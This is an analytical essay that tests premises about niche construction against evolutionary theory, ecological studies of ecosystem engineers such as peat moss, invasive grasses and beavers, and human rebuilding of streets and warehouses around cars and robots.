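Organisms could also make their environment worse. If they push it away twice as fast as they adapt to it (dE/dt = 2(E − O)), the gap between them keeps growing. Lewontin's equations allow any of these outcomes, so they describe feedback but are not evidence for premise 2, that changes suit the abilities of whoever makes them. Lewontin compared evolution under such feedback to walking on a trampoline, according to *Moving away from misleading metaphors*, a page on the website Niche Construction.

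The biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988, and his 2003 book with Laland and Feldman, *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*, developed the theory at length. The theory treats a population's niche as the sum of all the selection pressures on it. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) sets two conditions for niche construction: an organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on some population, which may belong to another species. It adds a third condition for evolution by niche construction, that at least one such population evolves in response.

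### Webs, soil and dams

A spider's web is an extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for an adaptation that genes produce outside the body. Genes for building better webs spread because those webs help the spiders that carry the genes. Niche construction theory also covers how the web affects selection on the spider's other traits. Spiders of the genus *Cyclosa*, for example, build dummy spiders in their webs to distract birds, a habit that could be useful only to an animal that already had a web. Odling-Smee and colleagues point out that the web itself does not pass to the next generation, because each spider spins its own.

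Worms inherit the soil that their ancestors worked. This is ecological inheritance, in which a modified environment passes to later generations, and it can delay evolution. Suppose one gene affects how much soil worms process and another affects how much mucus they secrete. Changes in burrowing may take many generations to alter the soil enough to affect selection on mucus. If selection on burrowing then reverses, mucus production can keep evolving in its original direction for some time, because the soil changes back slowly.

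Inherited changes can also be by-products. Laland and colleagues mention desert snails that produce soil by eating lichens growing inside rocks. The soil supports a desert ecosystem, but the snails did not evolve to make soil, so the soil is not an extended phenotype.

A beaver dam is both an extended phenotype and a form of niche construction, and families of beavers can maintain one for generations. Ecologists also call the beaver an ecosystem engineer, a species that changes the physical habitat and therefore the resources available to other species. *The Implications of Niche Construction* (Boogert, Paterson and Laland, 2006) credits Jones and colleagues with drawing attention to such species in 1994. A species can be an engineer even if nothing evolves as a result, whereas niche construction requires a change in selection.

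Premise 3, which requires changes to last, may be stricter than necessary. A short-lived change, such as a spider's web, can influence a population for a very long time if every generation makes it again.

### Construction that harms the constructor

White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods take over. Levins and Lewontin contrast the pines with beavers, whose ponds make the surroundings more hospitable to beavers. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), written by one advocate of the theory and four sceptics, describes parasites that damage their own environment by competing to extract resources from the same host, which kills it sooner.

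Laland, the advocate, accepts such cases but expects niche construction to benefit the constructor on average in the short term, because organisms that altered their surroundings at random would not survive for long. Effects that build up over generations may still be harmful. The sceptics reply that niche construction has no equivalent of natural selection, which systematically retains traits that increase fitness and removes those that reduce it.

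Natural selection doesn't always prevent self-inflicted damage. In a population that mixes freely, a gene that leads its carriers to eat more than their neighbours can spread even if it eventually exhausts the food, because the carriers benefit first and the whole population shares the later loss. *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations* (Lehmann, 2007) notes that a gene that spreads in this way can drive the population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

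*Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulated populations that could evolve niche-constructing behaviour and found mass extinctions, arms races and oscillations. The populations' ability to adapt was evolving at the same time, so niche construction may not have been the only cause.

### The free-rider problem

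Suppose five animals live together and any of them can dig a burrow. Digging reduces the builder's offspring by 3, and each burrow adds 10 offspring across the group. If all five benefit equally, each gains 2 offspring from the burrow, so a lone builder has a net loss of 1 while its neighbours gain 2 each. The table compares this with a case in which the builder gains 6 from the burrow and the other four animals gain 1 each.

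| Other animals | Equal shares: build | Equal shares: don't build | Builder keeps 6: build | Builder keeps 6: don't build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them builds | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All four build | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

If the five animals share equally, all of them do better when everyone builds than when nobody does, but each does better still by leaving the digging to others. Genes for building therefore tend to disappear. When the builder keeps 6 units, it gains by building, whatever its neighbours do.

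How much the builder must keep depends on its competitors. Keeping more than 3 units covers the cost, which is enough if the builder's offspring compete with those of the whole population. If they compete only with the neighbours' offspring, the builder has to do better than the neighbours. A builder that keeps 4 units has 1 left after the cost, but each neighbour gets 1.5. The builder would have to keep more than 4.4 units to do better than them.

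Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009), in *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*, modelled this problem with strains that divide their effort between niche construction and reproduction. When every strain could use the improved niche, competition tended to eliminate the builders, but builders that could monopolise the niche persisted. *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, a summary from the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research programme, mentions social spiders, which can keep the benefits of their webs for themselves and their offspring. It also describes how building can persist without a monopoly if the gene responsible benefits its carrier in some other way.

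Bacteria that feed on chitin, the tough material in crustacean shells, are a natural example of both the monopoly and the problem. They release enzymes that break the chitin into fragments that cells can absorb. In a 2026 review, *Spatial structure*, Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues explain that nearby cells are often close relatives and absorb much of the food before it drifts away. But the fragments also attract bacteria that eat them without helping to break down the chitin. The enzyme producers eventually start to disappear from the chitin particle, probably in part because of this competition.

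### Building for descendants

A builder's losses can be made up for by the benefit to its relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. If the four neighbours are the builder's full siblings, each unit they gain counts half as much as a unit gained by the builder. With equal shares, the builder loses 1 unit and the siblings gain 8 between them, which counts as 4. But if the siblings compete for the same few places in the next generation, one sibling's additional offspring push out another's. In Lehmann's model, this competition cancels the benefit to relatives in the same generation, though it would not cancel all of it if generations overlapped.

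Benefits to later generations can still make building worthwhile. In a large population that consists of many small groups, Lehmann showed that a gene for building spreads if

s + (1/N) Σ sₖₜ Pₖₜ > 0

Here s is the effect of building on the builder's own number of offspring, and is negative if building reduces that number. The sum runs over every place *k* and every later generation *t*. The term sₖₜ is the total effect of building on the number of offspring of the group living at *k* in generation *t*, and Pₖₜ is the chance that a member of that group inherited its copy of the gene from someone in the builder's group. Dividing Pₖₜ by N, the number of individuals in a group, gives the chance that this ancestor was the builder itself.

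Suppose an animal loses 3 units of fitness by building a burrow that is no use to it but is worth 10 units to a later group of five. The burrow loses a tenth of its value each generation, so the next group shares 9 units and the one after that 8.1. If a fifth of the young in each generation come from elsewhere, a member of the next group has a 16% chance of having inherited the gene for building from the builder, and the expected benefit to the builder's descendants in that generation is 1.44 units. Over all later generations the total is 5.14 units, more than the 3 the builder lost. If four-fifths of the young come from elsewhere, the total is only 0.44 units, and building dies out.

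The same reasoning applies to restraint. In another version of the model, eating less helps later generations only if it leaves more food than the animal gave up. Even then, restraint evolves only if descendants tend to stay nearby and animals don't range so widely that strangers benefit from the food they leave.

A builder's descendants can also benefit from lasting harm to others. Lehmann points to bacteria that release toxins against competing strains. If the toxins outlast the bacteria that made them, selection could favour this lasting harm. The behaviour would then have spread because it damages others, whereas premise 4 requires only that the damage be a side effect.

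In *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non-adaptive environmental conditioning*, Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2022) simulated building in populations of 512 individuals, divided into groups of 2 to 32. In the main runs, an unmodified environment halved an individual's chance of survival, while building put the most active builders at a disadvantage of only about 1%. The amount of building that had evolved after 1,000 generations depended on who benefited from it. When individuals moved to another group before the environment affected their survival, more movement led to less building. When they moved afterwards, builders had already benefited from their own work, so movement made little difference except in the smallest groups.

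Scheiner and colleagues also found that individuals had a stronger tendency to build when what they built decayed quickly, whereas in Lehmann's model durability helps building to evolve. The two findings can be reconciled because Lehmann's builder loses fitness overall by building, and its descendants must gain enough to make up for the loss. A builder that benefits in its own lifetime gains less from durability, since the future users of a long-lasting improvement may be unrelated to it.

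In groups of 32 with slow decay, about half of the simulations ended with almost no building. In about a third, the population became stuck building so much that the environment was further from the ideal than if no one had built anything. This harmful outcome occurred only under a narrow set of conditions, and every simulation began with a fair amount of building. When the best amount of building varied from place to place, groups evolved different amounts only under very strong selection.

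### A separate process or another cause of selection?

In a review of the 2003 book titled *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) accepted that organisms often change their environments but doubted that the book had lived up to its claims. They argued that biologists had already developed suitable theories wherever they had found interesting examples, such as plants that prepare the ground for the species that replace them. They still valued the book for connecting separate fields.

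Ten years later, Scott-Phillips and colleagues tested the two positions on a case from human evolution. Many adults cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but gene variants that let adults digest it are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming. The sceptics argue that farming changed what people ate and natural selection then favoured these variants, just as it would have favoured other genes after a change in climate. They recognise four evolutionary processes (selection, mutation, migration and random drift) and regard niche construction as something that can trigger them.

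Laland replied that farming differs from a change in climate because people's own knowledge guides it, and because the practice and the gene can reinforce each other for generations. Treating farming as a background condition leaves out what caused and directed the genetic change. Laland also credits researchers sympathetic to niche construction with helping to show that dairy farming came before the variants spread, when many biologists had assumed the reverse. The sceptics answer that standard theory explains this order equally well. Both sides agree that standard theory could in principle deal with any such case, so they disagree mainly about what should count as a process and which approach leads to better research.

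They also disagree about how broad the definition should be. At its broadest, niche construction covers every change an organism makes to the world, including the layer of warm air around a mammal and the chemicals its corpse releases into the soil. The sceptics ask how biologists could have neglected something that includes everything organisms do. Laland defends the breadth by arguing that effects that look trivial can matter, as when seabird droppings turn an island's shrubland into grassland. He would use the label only where it leads to new insights. Laland and colleagues later narrowed the definition somewhat by requiring an effect on selection.

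Even the narrower definition includes moving to a new environment, because a population that moves faces different selection. It therefore covers both walking to the centre of a maze and building a staircase, which Salge and Polani's replacement test separates. *Do I build or do I move* (2021), by Scheiner, Barfield and Holt, treats choosing a habitat and constructing one as separate ways of adapting. Their 2022 paper also distinguishes construction that evolved because it benefits the builder from incidental changes, which it calls environmental conditioning. This distinction limits what examples of niche construction can show about premise 2, because an incidental change may not suit the organism that made it.

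There is also less evidence that building affects the builder's own evolution than the number of examples suggests. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building influenced the later evolution of the builder or any other species. They list yeast among the better-studied exceptions, because it changes fruit in a way that attracts fruit flies, which help it spread.

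Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022) tried to resolve the dispute with a causal model in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*. They argue that adaptation depends on the match between an organism and its environment, and that an organism can improve the match by changing either one. In their model, natural selection is one driver of adaptive evolution, and another is that parents pass on useful responses by means other than genes. Parents that improve a burrow and leave it to their young could then contribute to adaptive evolution without any genetic change. The sceptics define evolution as a change in gene frequencies, so for them the inherited burrow would matter only through its effect on which genes spread.

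## What habitat-changing species do to other species

Niche construction also changes conditions for species other than the builder. A beaver's pond drowns nearby trees but gives frogs somewhere to breed. The ecological version of premise 4 is that a species makes others worse off when it alters a habitat in its own favour. Ecologists have tested a similar claim by comparing places with and without ecosystem engineers, usually counting the species in each.

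### Averages across many engineers

*Ecosystem engineering effects on species diversity across ecosystems* (Romero et al., 2015) combined 122 studies of animals that alter habitats. On average, communities had 25% more species where such an animal was present, though individual effects could be positive or negative and ranged from trivial to very large. Animals that created new habitats had stronger effects than those that modified existing ones or churned up sediment. Effects were also larger in the tropics and, on land, in dry places such as deserts.

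A 25% rise in the number of species doesn't mean that the existing species benefited. If a community of 20 species loses eight and gains 13 others, it ends up with 25, even though 40% of the original species have gone. A species count also stays the same if a species becomes rarer without disappearing.

A beetle in *Oncideres*, a group known as twig-girdlers, creates habitat for other insects by cutting a ring around a branch. This kills the wood beyond the cut, which other insects then colonise. *Insects as Stem Engineers* compared branches girdled by the beetle with branches that researchers had cut in imitation and branches left alone. In each of three years, 80–85% fewer species of later colonists emerged from the untouched branches than from the beetle's own. The imitation branches fell in between, so the cutting accounts for part of the difference and the beetle's presence for the rest.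 The count does not include the effect on the tree, which lost the branch.

Fossils show a similar pattern over a much longer period. *Marine biodiversity was greater in the presence of ecosystem engineers* (Cribb, Darroch and Gearty, 2026) uses 565,064 fossil records to compare rock formations with and without burrowing animals or reef-builders over the last 538 million years. It measures diversity with the entropy formula, using each genus's share of the fossils. Diversity was higher alongside these engineers in most periods, but the effect of reef-builders sometimes disappeared or became slightly negative, as it did early in the Jurassic.

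Cribb and colleagues still found positive effects when they compared only formations with similar rock types or water depths. But burrowers and reef-builders may have lived in places that already suited many other animals. Body fossils also rarely show what an animal did, so the researchers had to assume that any animal from a burrowing or reef-building group had altered its surroundings.

### Engineers that arrive from elsewhere

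The average is very different for invasive species in the sea. In *Diverse effects of invasive ecosystem engineers on marine biodiversity and ecosystem functions* (2017), Guy-Haim, Lyons and colleagues drew 384 comparisons from 139 papers. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages with and without the invader, measured in within-group standard deviations.

Across 55 comparisons of species numbers, the average *g* was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.32), so there was no clear effect on average. Individually, 33 of the comparisons found a significant effect, with fewer species where the invader was present in 18 and more in 15. Invasive bivalves such as oysters tended to increase the number of species, as did invaders of mudflats, where a shell may be the only hard surface for some distance. In the Mediterranean, the average effect was negative.

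The results for individual species are more relevant to premise 4 because they show what happened to particular neighbours. Species were significantly less abundant with the invader in 27 of 82 comparisons and more abundant in 22. The average effect was slightly negative but not statistically significant. *Harnessing meta-analyses' insights in ecology and evolution research* warns that the average of such varied results is a poor guide to any one case.

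The two reviews differ in too many ways to show that engineers help only the species they evolved with. Romero and colleagues studied only animals and included habitats on land, whereas more than half of the invaders in the marine review were plants or seaweeds. Invaders also eat and compete with other species, so a comparison of places with and without an invader includes those effects along with the engineering. Neither average is limited to changes that benefit the engineer, so individual mechanisms are better evidence on whether such changes harm other species.

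### How peat moss makes a bog

*Sphagnum*, or peat moss, is probably the clearest case of a plant that benefits by making a place worse for others. It has no roots and gets most of its water and nutrients from rain. Its dead tissue decays slowly, losing 10–20% of its mass a year near the surface of a bog, while the leaves of most other plants lose 40–80% in their own habitats. The moss decays just as slowly in more fertile soil, so the main cause of the slow decay is its own chemistry.

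The dead moss builds up as peat. As the peat collapses under its own weight, its pores shrink and water can barely drain through it, so the ground stays waterlogged and short of oxygen. Peat also conducts heat poorly, which keeps the soil cold and shortens the growing season for roots. These conditions hardly affect the living moss, which grows in the light and relative warmth at the top.

Trees fare much worse. In Alaskan bogs, the trunks of several species thickened at only 9–27% of their rate on the best mineral soil nearby. Stunted trees cast less shade and draw less water, and both effects help the moss grow and produce more peat.

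Ecologists disagree about how bogs become acid. The usual explanation is that living *Sphagnum* takes up minerals such as calcium from the water and releases hydrogen ions in exchange. Soudzilovskaia, Cornelissen and colleagues (2010), in *Similar cation exchange capacities among bryophyte species refute a presumed mechanism*, measured this exchange capacity in 20 common subarctic mosses and their relatives. The brown mosses that grow in alkaline fens before *Sphagnum* takes over had about the same capacity as *Sphagnum*, but fen peat neutralised the acid they released. The exchange therefore doesn't explain why one place becomes an acid bog and another stays an alkaline fen. Peat build-up may matter more, because it raises the surface out of reach of mineral-rich groundwater.

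If the moss holds other plants back, they should grow better where something damages it. *Interferences between Sphagnum and vascular plants* (2003) reports that they do. But its main example of damage is airborne pollution, which could also fertilise the other plants directly if it contains nitrogen.

Certain *Sphagnum* species build hummocks that stand clear of the water, where shrubs and small trees can root, and the woody stems help to hold the hummocks up. Kolari and Tahvanainen (2023), in *Inference of future bog succession trajectory from spatial chronosequence*, studied 23 Finnish mires, most of which they chose because aerial photographs showed *Sphagnum* spreading over wet fen. The number of plant species per plot rose from fen to bog, partly because these fens were already poor in minerals. But the bogs resembled one another more than the fens did, so each site could gain species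 while the region lost some of its variety. The researchers compared zones of different ages rather than following one zone over time, and a warming climate was probably helping the moss to spread.

### Plants that change their own soil

The bog is an example of positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a plant makes its soil less suitable for its own seedlings. Ecologists can tell the two apart by growing each of two species both in soil it has occupied and in soil the other has occupied. The weights below are invented to show how the comparison works.

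| Soil | Growth of species A | Growth of species B |
|---|---|---|
| New to both species | 10 g | 10 g |
| Previously occupied by A | 8 g | 3 g |
| Previously occupied by B | 6 g | 7 g |

A standard measure of feedback adds up how much better each species grows in its own soil than in the other's:

feedback = (A in A's soil − A in B's soil) + (B in B's soil − B in A's soil)

Here that is (8 − 6) + (7 − 3), or 6 grams. The feedback is positive, so whichever species establishes itself first tends to keep the ground. Yet each species has made the soil worse for itself than new soil would be. A plant can gain an advantage by damaging its surroundings if the damage harms its competitors more.

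If disease organisms instead reduced A to 2 grams in its own soil and left B at 9 grams there, the feedback would be (2 − 6) + (7 − 9), or −6 grams. Each species would then grow better where the other had been, making it harder for either to take over. Black cherry trees in North America are a real example. A mould-like microbe builds up in the soil beneath a mature tree and kills many of the cherry seedlings that sprout there, which leaves space for other species. In experiments, more seedlings survive when researchers sterilise the soil first.

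Computer models suggest that the outcome also depends on how similar the species' needs are. In *Ecotone formation through ecological niche construction*, many weak engineers with similar requirements could together improve an environment that none could have changed much alone. In *Strong species-environment feedback shapes plant community assembly along environmental gradients*, each species brought the ground it reached closer to its own ideal conditions. Moderately strong engineering increased competition and drove out the weaker competitors.

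### Grasses that bring fire

Some invasive grasses change a habitat by helping fire spread. In dry parts of the western United States, native shrubs grow far enough apart that fire historically did not spread easily between them. Annual grasses such as cheatgrass fill the gaps and dry out earlier in the year than native plants. Fires in the grass kill many of the shrubs. The grass then grows back from seed faster than the shrubs do and fuels another fire.

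*Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions* (Fusco, Finn and colleagues, 2019) tested the first half of this cycle for 12 grasses. The study divided the land into squares 500 metres across and compared invaded squares with others nearby. For eight of the grasses, invaded squares were 27–230% more likely to have burned between 2000 and 2015. With common Mediterranean grass, for example, 16.5% of invaded squares burned, compared with 5% of the others. For all six grasses with enough data to test, fires were also 24–150% more frequent in invaded squares.

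People may account for part of this, since they spread the grasses and start 84% of wildfires in the United States. Fusco and colleagues included human activity in their statistical models. For eight species, the presence of the grass still significantly predicted whether land burned, and for six it predicted how often. But the grasses explained no more than 5.9% of the variation in any model. The researchers attribute this partly to patchy records and think the true effect is probably larger.

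In *Invasive grass influences on the fire cycle and treatment effectiveness*, Costanzo and Munson (2026) reviewed 204 articles to examine the second half of the cycle, how fire affects cheatgrass. Fire kills many cheatgrass seeds, so burned land at first had less cheatgrass than unburned land. Within two years the amounts were equal, and after ten years burned land had 22 times as much. The surviving grass can take up water and nutrients quickly while the native plants are still recovering.

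By contrast, one of the perennial grasses in the review increased after fire but fell back to its level on unburned land within about three years. Costanzo and Munson suggest that it was competing with native perennial grasses that had a similar structure and history of fire. *Fire season and drought influence fire effects on invasive grasses* (2025) combined 31 studies of six invasive bluestem grasses and found that fires from summer to early winter harmed them while largely sparing native grasses.

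These cases suggest that neighbouring species cope better with a disturbance they have evolved with, though a shared history is not always enough. After herds of wild and domestic grazing animals collapsed on the Kazakh and Russian steppes in the early 1990s, native grasses grew tall and fires became larger and more frequent. The grasses recovered quickly from each fire, while dwarf shrubs and many other plants declined, according to *Collapse and recovery of livestock systems shape fire regimes*. These species had long lived together, but the grasses could dominate without grazing animals to keep the fuel down.

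Whether a species survives fires depends on the time between them as well as on whether it has ever experienced fire before. Suppose fire kills a tree species that regrows only from seed, and its seedlings take 15 years to produce seeds. The population can survive a fire every 20 years. If fires come every ten years, each one kills the young trees before they reproduce, and the population disappears once the stored seed runs out.

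### Whether the old community can return

A grassland that has replaced shrubs might be temporary or lasting. Ecologists call two communities alternative stable states if either could persist indefinitely under the same external conditions, such as climate and soil type. *A grass–fire cycle eliminates an obligate-seeding tree in a tropical savanna* applies this idea to grassy land that burns often and woody land that rarely burns, either of which may maintain itself in the same place.

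A simple equation shows how this can happen. Let *x* be the fraction of the land covered by grass, and suppose it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3)

If grass covers less than 30% of the land, the last bracket is negative and the grass dies out. If it covers more, fires are frequent enough for it to spread until it covers everything. Reducing grass cover on a fully invaded site to 20% would therefore let the shrubs return without further help, but if it were reduced only to 40%, the grass would spread again.

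Field observations are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire* compared sites in a semi-arid shrubland that had burned only once, between 4 and 32 years earlier. Native diversity was no higher at the sites that had burned longest ago, and it was lower where there was more annual grass. Recovery could still be under way, since 32 years may be a short time for a slow-growing shrub. The sites might also have differed before they burned.

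Attempts to remove the grass provide more direct evidence, because they push the system back toward its earlier state. Costanzo and Munson found that cheatgrass returned to its pretreatment level within about three years, and medusahead, another annual grass, within about five. Treatments often worked better when managers combined or repeated them, as we would expect if there were a threshold. But cheatgrass would also return without fire if seeds remained in the soil or blew in from nearby land.

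A better test would be to clear plots to several levels, sow native seed in all of them and then leave them alone. If only the lightly cleared plots went back to grass, a threshold would be the likely explanation. Without sowing, a shrub might fail to return only because no seeds are left nearby, a loss that is also hard to reverse but has a different remedy.

Bogs can change back when their water supply changes. Lamers and colleagues (1999) describe a degraded bog, dominated by birch and purple moor grass, that was flooded. The flooding killed both plants, and within 10–15 years several kinds of *Sphagnum* had formed a typical bog on floating peat. Birch and purple moor grass then colonised the new bog too. These shifts show that neither the moss nor its competitors dominated the site permanently, but they are not evidence of two stable states under the same conditions, because the water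 level had changed.

### Beavers in two kinds of forest

In North America, beavers live alongside trees such as willow and aspen, which can sprout again from stumps or roots after a beaver cuts them down. Laland and colleagues point out that a dam and its pond can outlast the beavers that made them. When the dam fails, the pond drains and leaves a meadow, which trees may later recolonise.

In 1946, Argentina released Canadian beavers on Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, hoping to start a fur trade. The forests there are mainly southern beeches, which cope badly with flooding, and the most common species seldom regrows from a cut stump. Ponds and open meadows have replaced forest along many streams, and young beeches are slow to return even after the beavers leave. Beavers thrive and build in much the same way in North America, so the trees' ability to recover is an important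 part of the difference in how the forests fare. Another part is that Tierra del Fuego lacks the wolves and bears that prey on beavers in North America, and a larger beaver population dams more streams.

The number of dams matters because it determines whether ponds add a habitat or replace the existing one. In a hypothetical valley, the forested stream banks support 40 plant species and a beaver pond supports 30, ten of which also live in the forest. Each pond lowers the local count from 40 to 30. If some forest remains, the valley as a whole now has 60 species. If ponds replace all of the forest, the valley has 30, and the plants that lived only in the forest are gone.

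There is good evidence that variety in a habitat usually helps the species living there. Sola and Griffin (2025), in *Resolving the context-dependency of local heterogeneity–diversity relationships across rocky reefs worldwide*, analysed 144 studies and found that every form of variety they examined, from rough surfaces to mussels of mixed sizes, was associated with greater diversity. Small and mobile species benefited most, perhaps because crevices that shelter small crabs are too small for large fish. More variety also reduced grazing, which benefits seaweed but could leave less food for the animals that eat it.

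The number of species can rise even when a forest is lost. In Tierra del Fuego, the sunny meadows that beavers leave behind can have more herb species than the shaded forest floor had, and many of those species were introduced from other continents. Counting only herbs would make the site look improved even though its beeches were gone.

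## Roads, workplaces and power grids rebuilt for machines

People, rather than the machines themselves, do most of the building that makes places suit machines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) extends the idea to any surroundings that people adapt to a machine's limited abilities.

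A dishwasher is a simple example. A robot that washed dishes at a sink would have to recognise each object and handle it correctly. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines one that scrubs a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistakes a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher avoids these problems because it works inside a waterproof box, where racks hold the dishes still and jets spray them all alike. People also adapt to the machine. They load it so that the jets can reach the dishes, and many buy dishwasher-safe plates. Floridi warns that technologies could lead people to make such adjustments on a much larger scale, because adjusting may be the best or only way to make things work.

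### The argument about enveloping

Floridi's main claim is that machines have succeeded mostly because people made the world friendlier to them, not because the machines became intelligent. In an article for the Financial Times, Floridi gave the example of industrial robots, which build cars in environments made for them, and concluded that fears of superintelligent machines were scientifically unjustified. That doesn't follow, because helping weak machines in the past doesn't limit how capable later ones can become, as with the stair-climbing vacuum, which needs no ramp.

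Owners can therefore either envelop a machine's surroundings or use a more capable machine, and they will tend to choose whichever costs less. Better machines need fewer alterations to work at all, but there may also be more of them, and heavy use can justify an alteration that saves a little time on each trip, like the ramp for a thousand parcels.

Robbins uses the idea to protect people. A machine with rotating blades and swinging hammers may be acceptable inside a closed arena, even if nobody understands how it decides what to do. But the barrier also shuts people out of that space. Robbins therefore argues that we should work out what envelope a machine needs before introducing it, so that we can refuse the machine if the drawbacks are too great.

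Judging what people lose means asking what they could do in a place before the change, what they can do afterwards, and which people we mean. Averages can hide losses, just as a rising species count can hide the disappearance of a forest. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, which applies niche construction theory to human societies, argues that technology pressures people to adapt, and that the money and skills they need to do so are unevenly distributed. A new road, for example, can help people who buy cars while stranding those who can't afford them.

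### The car and the American street

In an interview with Conditio Humana, Floridi compared the scale of digital change with that of the car, but thought it was much less visible. The car's effects on American cities are unusually well documented. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) describes how horse-drawn vehicles, streetcars, pedestrians, pushcart vendors and children at play shared the streets at the start of the twentieth century. Most city people thought anyone could use a street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that, as late as 1926, nothing in Chicago's law stopped pedestrians from using any part of the roadway at any time.

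This arrangement conflicted with the car's main advantage, speed. In 1906, the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. Drivers often ignored such limits, and traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. According to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, half of those pedestrians were children under 16.

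Many people wanted to adapt the car to the street. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off car engines at 25 miles per hour. The local car industry paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. As Norton explains, the episode convinced carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

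Motoring clubs promoted the word "jaywalker," from "jay," an insult for an unsophisticated country person, to ridicule people who crossed wherever they liked. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians they were jaywalking, and at a safety parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. A carmakers' association gave newspapers blank accident forms and sent back statistics it had compiled from the completed ones. One of its leaders was blaming pedestrians for most accidents before any completed forms had arrived.

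Los Angeles turned these ideas into law. In 1924, a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a new code, which took effect in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to stay within crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they had the right to stop traffic by raising a hand, but they didn't use it because nobody believed cars would stop. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it publicised the rules, and police later whistled at offenders to embarrass them. Other cities copied the code.

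The Los Angeles club then proposed tunnels for children walking to school, and voters agreed to pay for them. The tunnels protected children but also let cars move faster overhead. Norton recounts that by 1930 traffic engineers were trying to ease the flow of motor vehicles by restricting other users or rebuilding streets, and that over the next four decades cities were transformed around the car.

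Drivers could now travel quickly through a city and companies gained a market, but pedestrians could no longer cross anywhere they liked and children lost a place to play. Some of this harm came before anyone rebuilt the streets, because many of these people had already started avoiding the roadway when cars made it dangerous. A pedestrian with a signal and a marked crossing may have been better off than on a street full of fast cars and no rules, but had fewer options than on a street in 1900 or one where cars could not exceed 25 miles per hour.

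Historians disagree about how far the public chose this outcome. One account is that Americans rebuilt their cities because they preferred to drive. Norton denies that a democratic majority chose the change. The votes in Cincinnati and Los Angeles suggest considerable public support. But the industry had spent heavily to influence the Cincinnati vote, neither ballot asked residents to give up their right to the roadway, and the children who lost the most could not vote.

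The people who made, sold and drove cars changed the streets, so this history is evidence about people accommodating machines rather than machines reshaping their environments directly. It also supports premise 4, that what suits the machine can suit people worse, at least for pedestrians.

### Robotic warehouses

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect items. In many of its robotic warehouses, robots carry the shelves to workers, who stand at fixed stations and normally stay out of the area where the robots drive. Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting.

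The new layout spares workers long walks and heavy lifting, but it also lets managers demand faster work. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, described in Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected about 100 items an hour from workers in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The robots make the higher rate possible, but managers set the target and could have raised it less, which would have left workers some of the benefit of less walking.

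Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran compared injuries at warehouses with and without robots. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, those that cause people to miss work, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest at busy times such as the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work less physically exhausting, but some described burnout or said they "zone out."

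Whether total injuries rise depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. Suppose a traditional site has four of each per 100 workers each year. Applying the two percentages gives about 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the total rises from 8 to 9.5. If the site started with six severe and two non-severe injuries, the total would fall from 8 to about 7.1.

Different definitions also help explain why older figures seem to contradict this study. In 2019, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% more than its other sites, according to an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, that OnLabor reported. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties, but many light-duty injuries count as non-severe in the newer study. The Nation (2024) reported 5.1 light-duty injuries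 per 100 employees at Amazon, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry. An Amazon representative replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes.

Amazon says its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell 43% in the six years to 2025, and its rate of injuries that cause missed work fell 70%. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, found that the injury rate fell only about 10% between 2020 and 2024, from 6.6 to 6.0 per 100 workers. These figures cover different years and places, so they can both be right. Amazon has called research linking its robots to injuries flawed and outdated, and much of the coalition's comparison of robotic and traditional sites does use data from 2017 to 2020. Neither set of company-wide figures isolates the effect of robots, because Amazon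 also changed its equipment, training and procedures.

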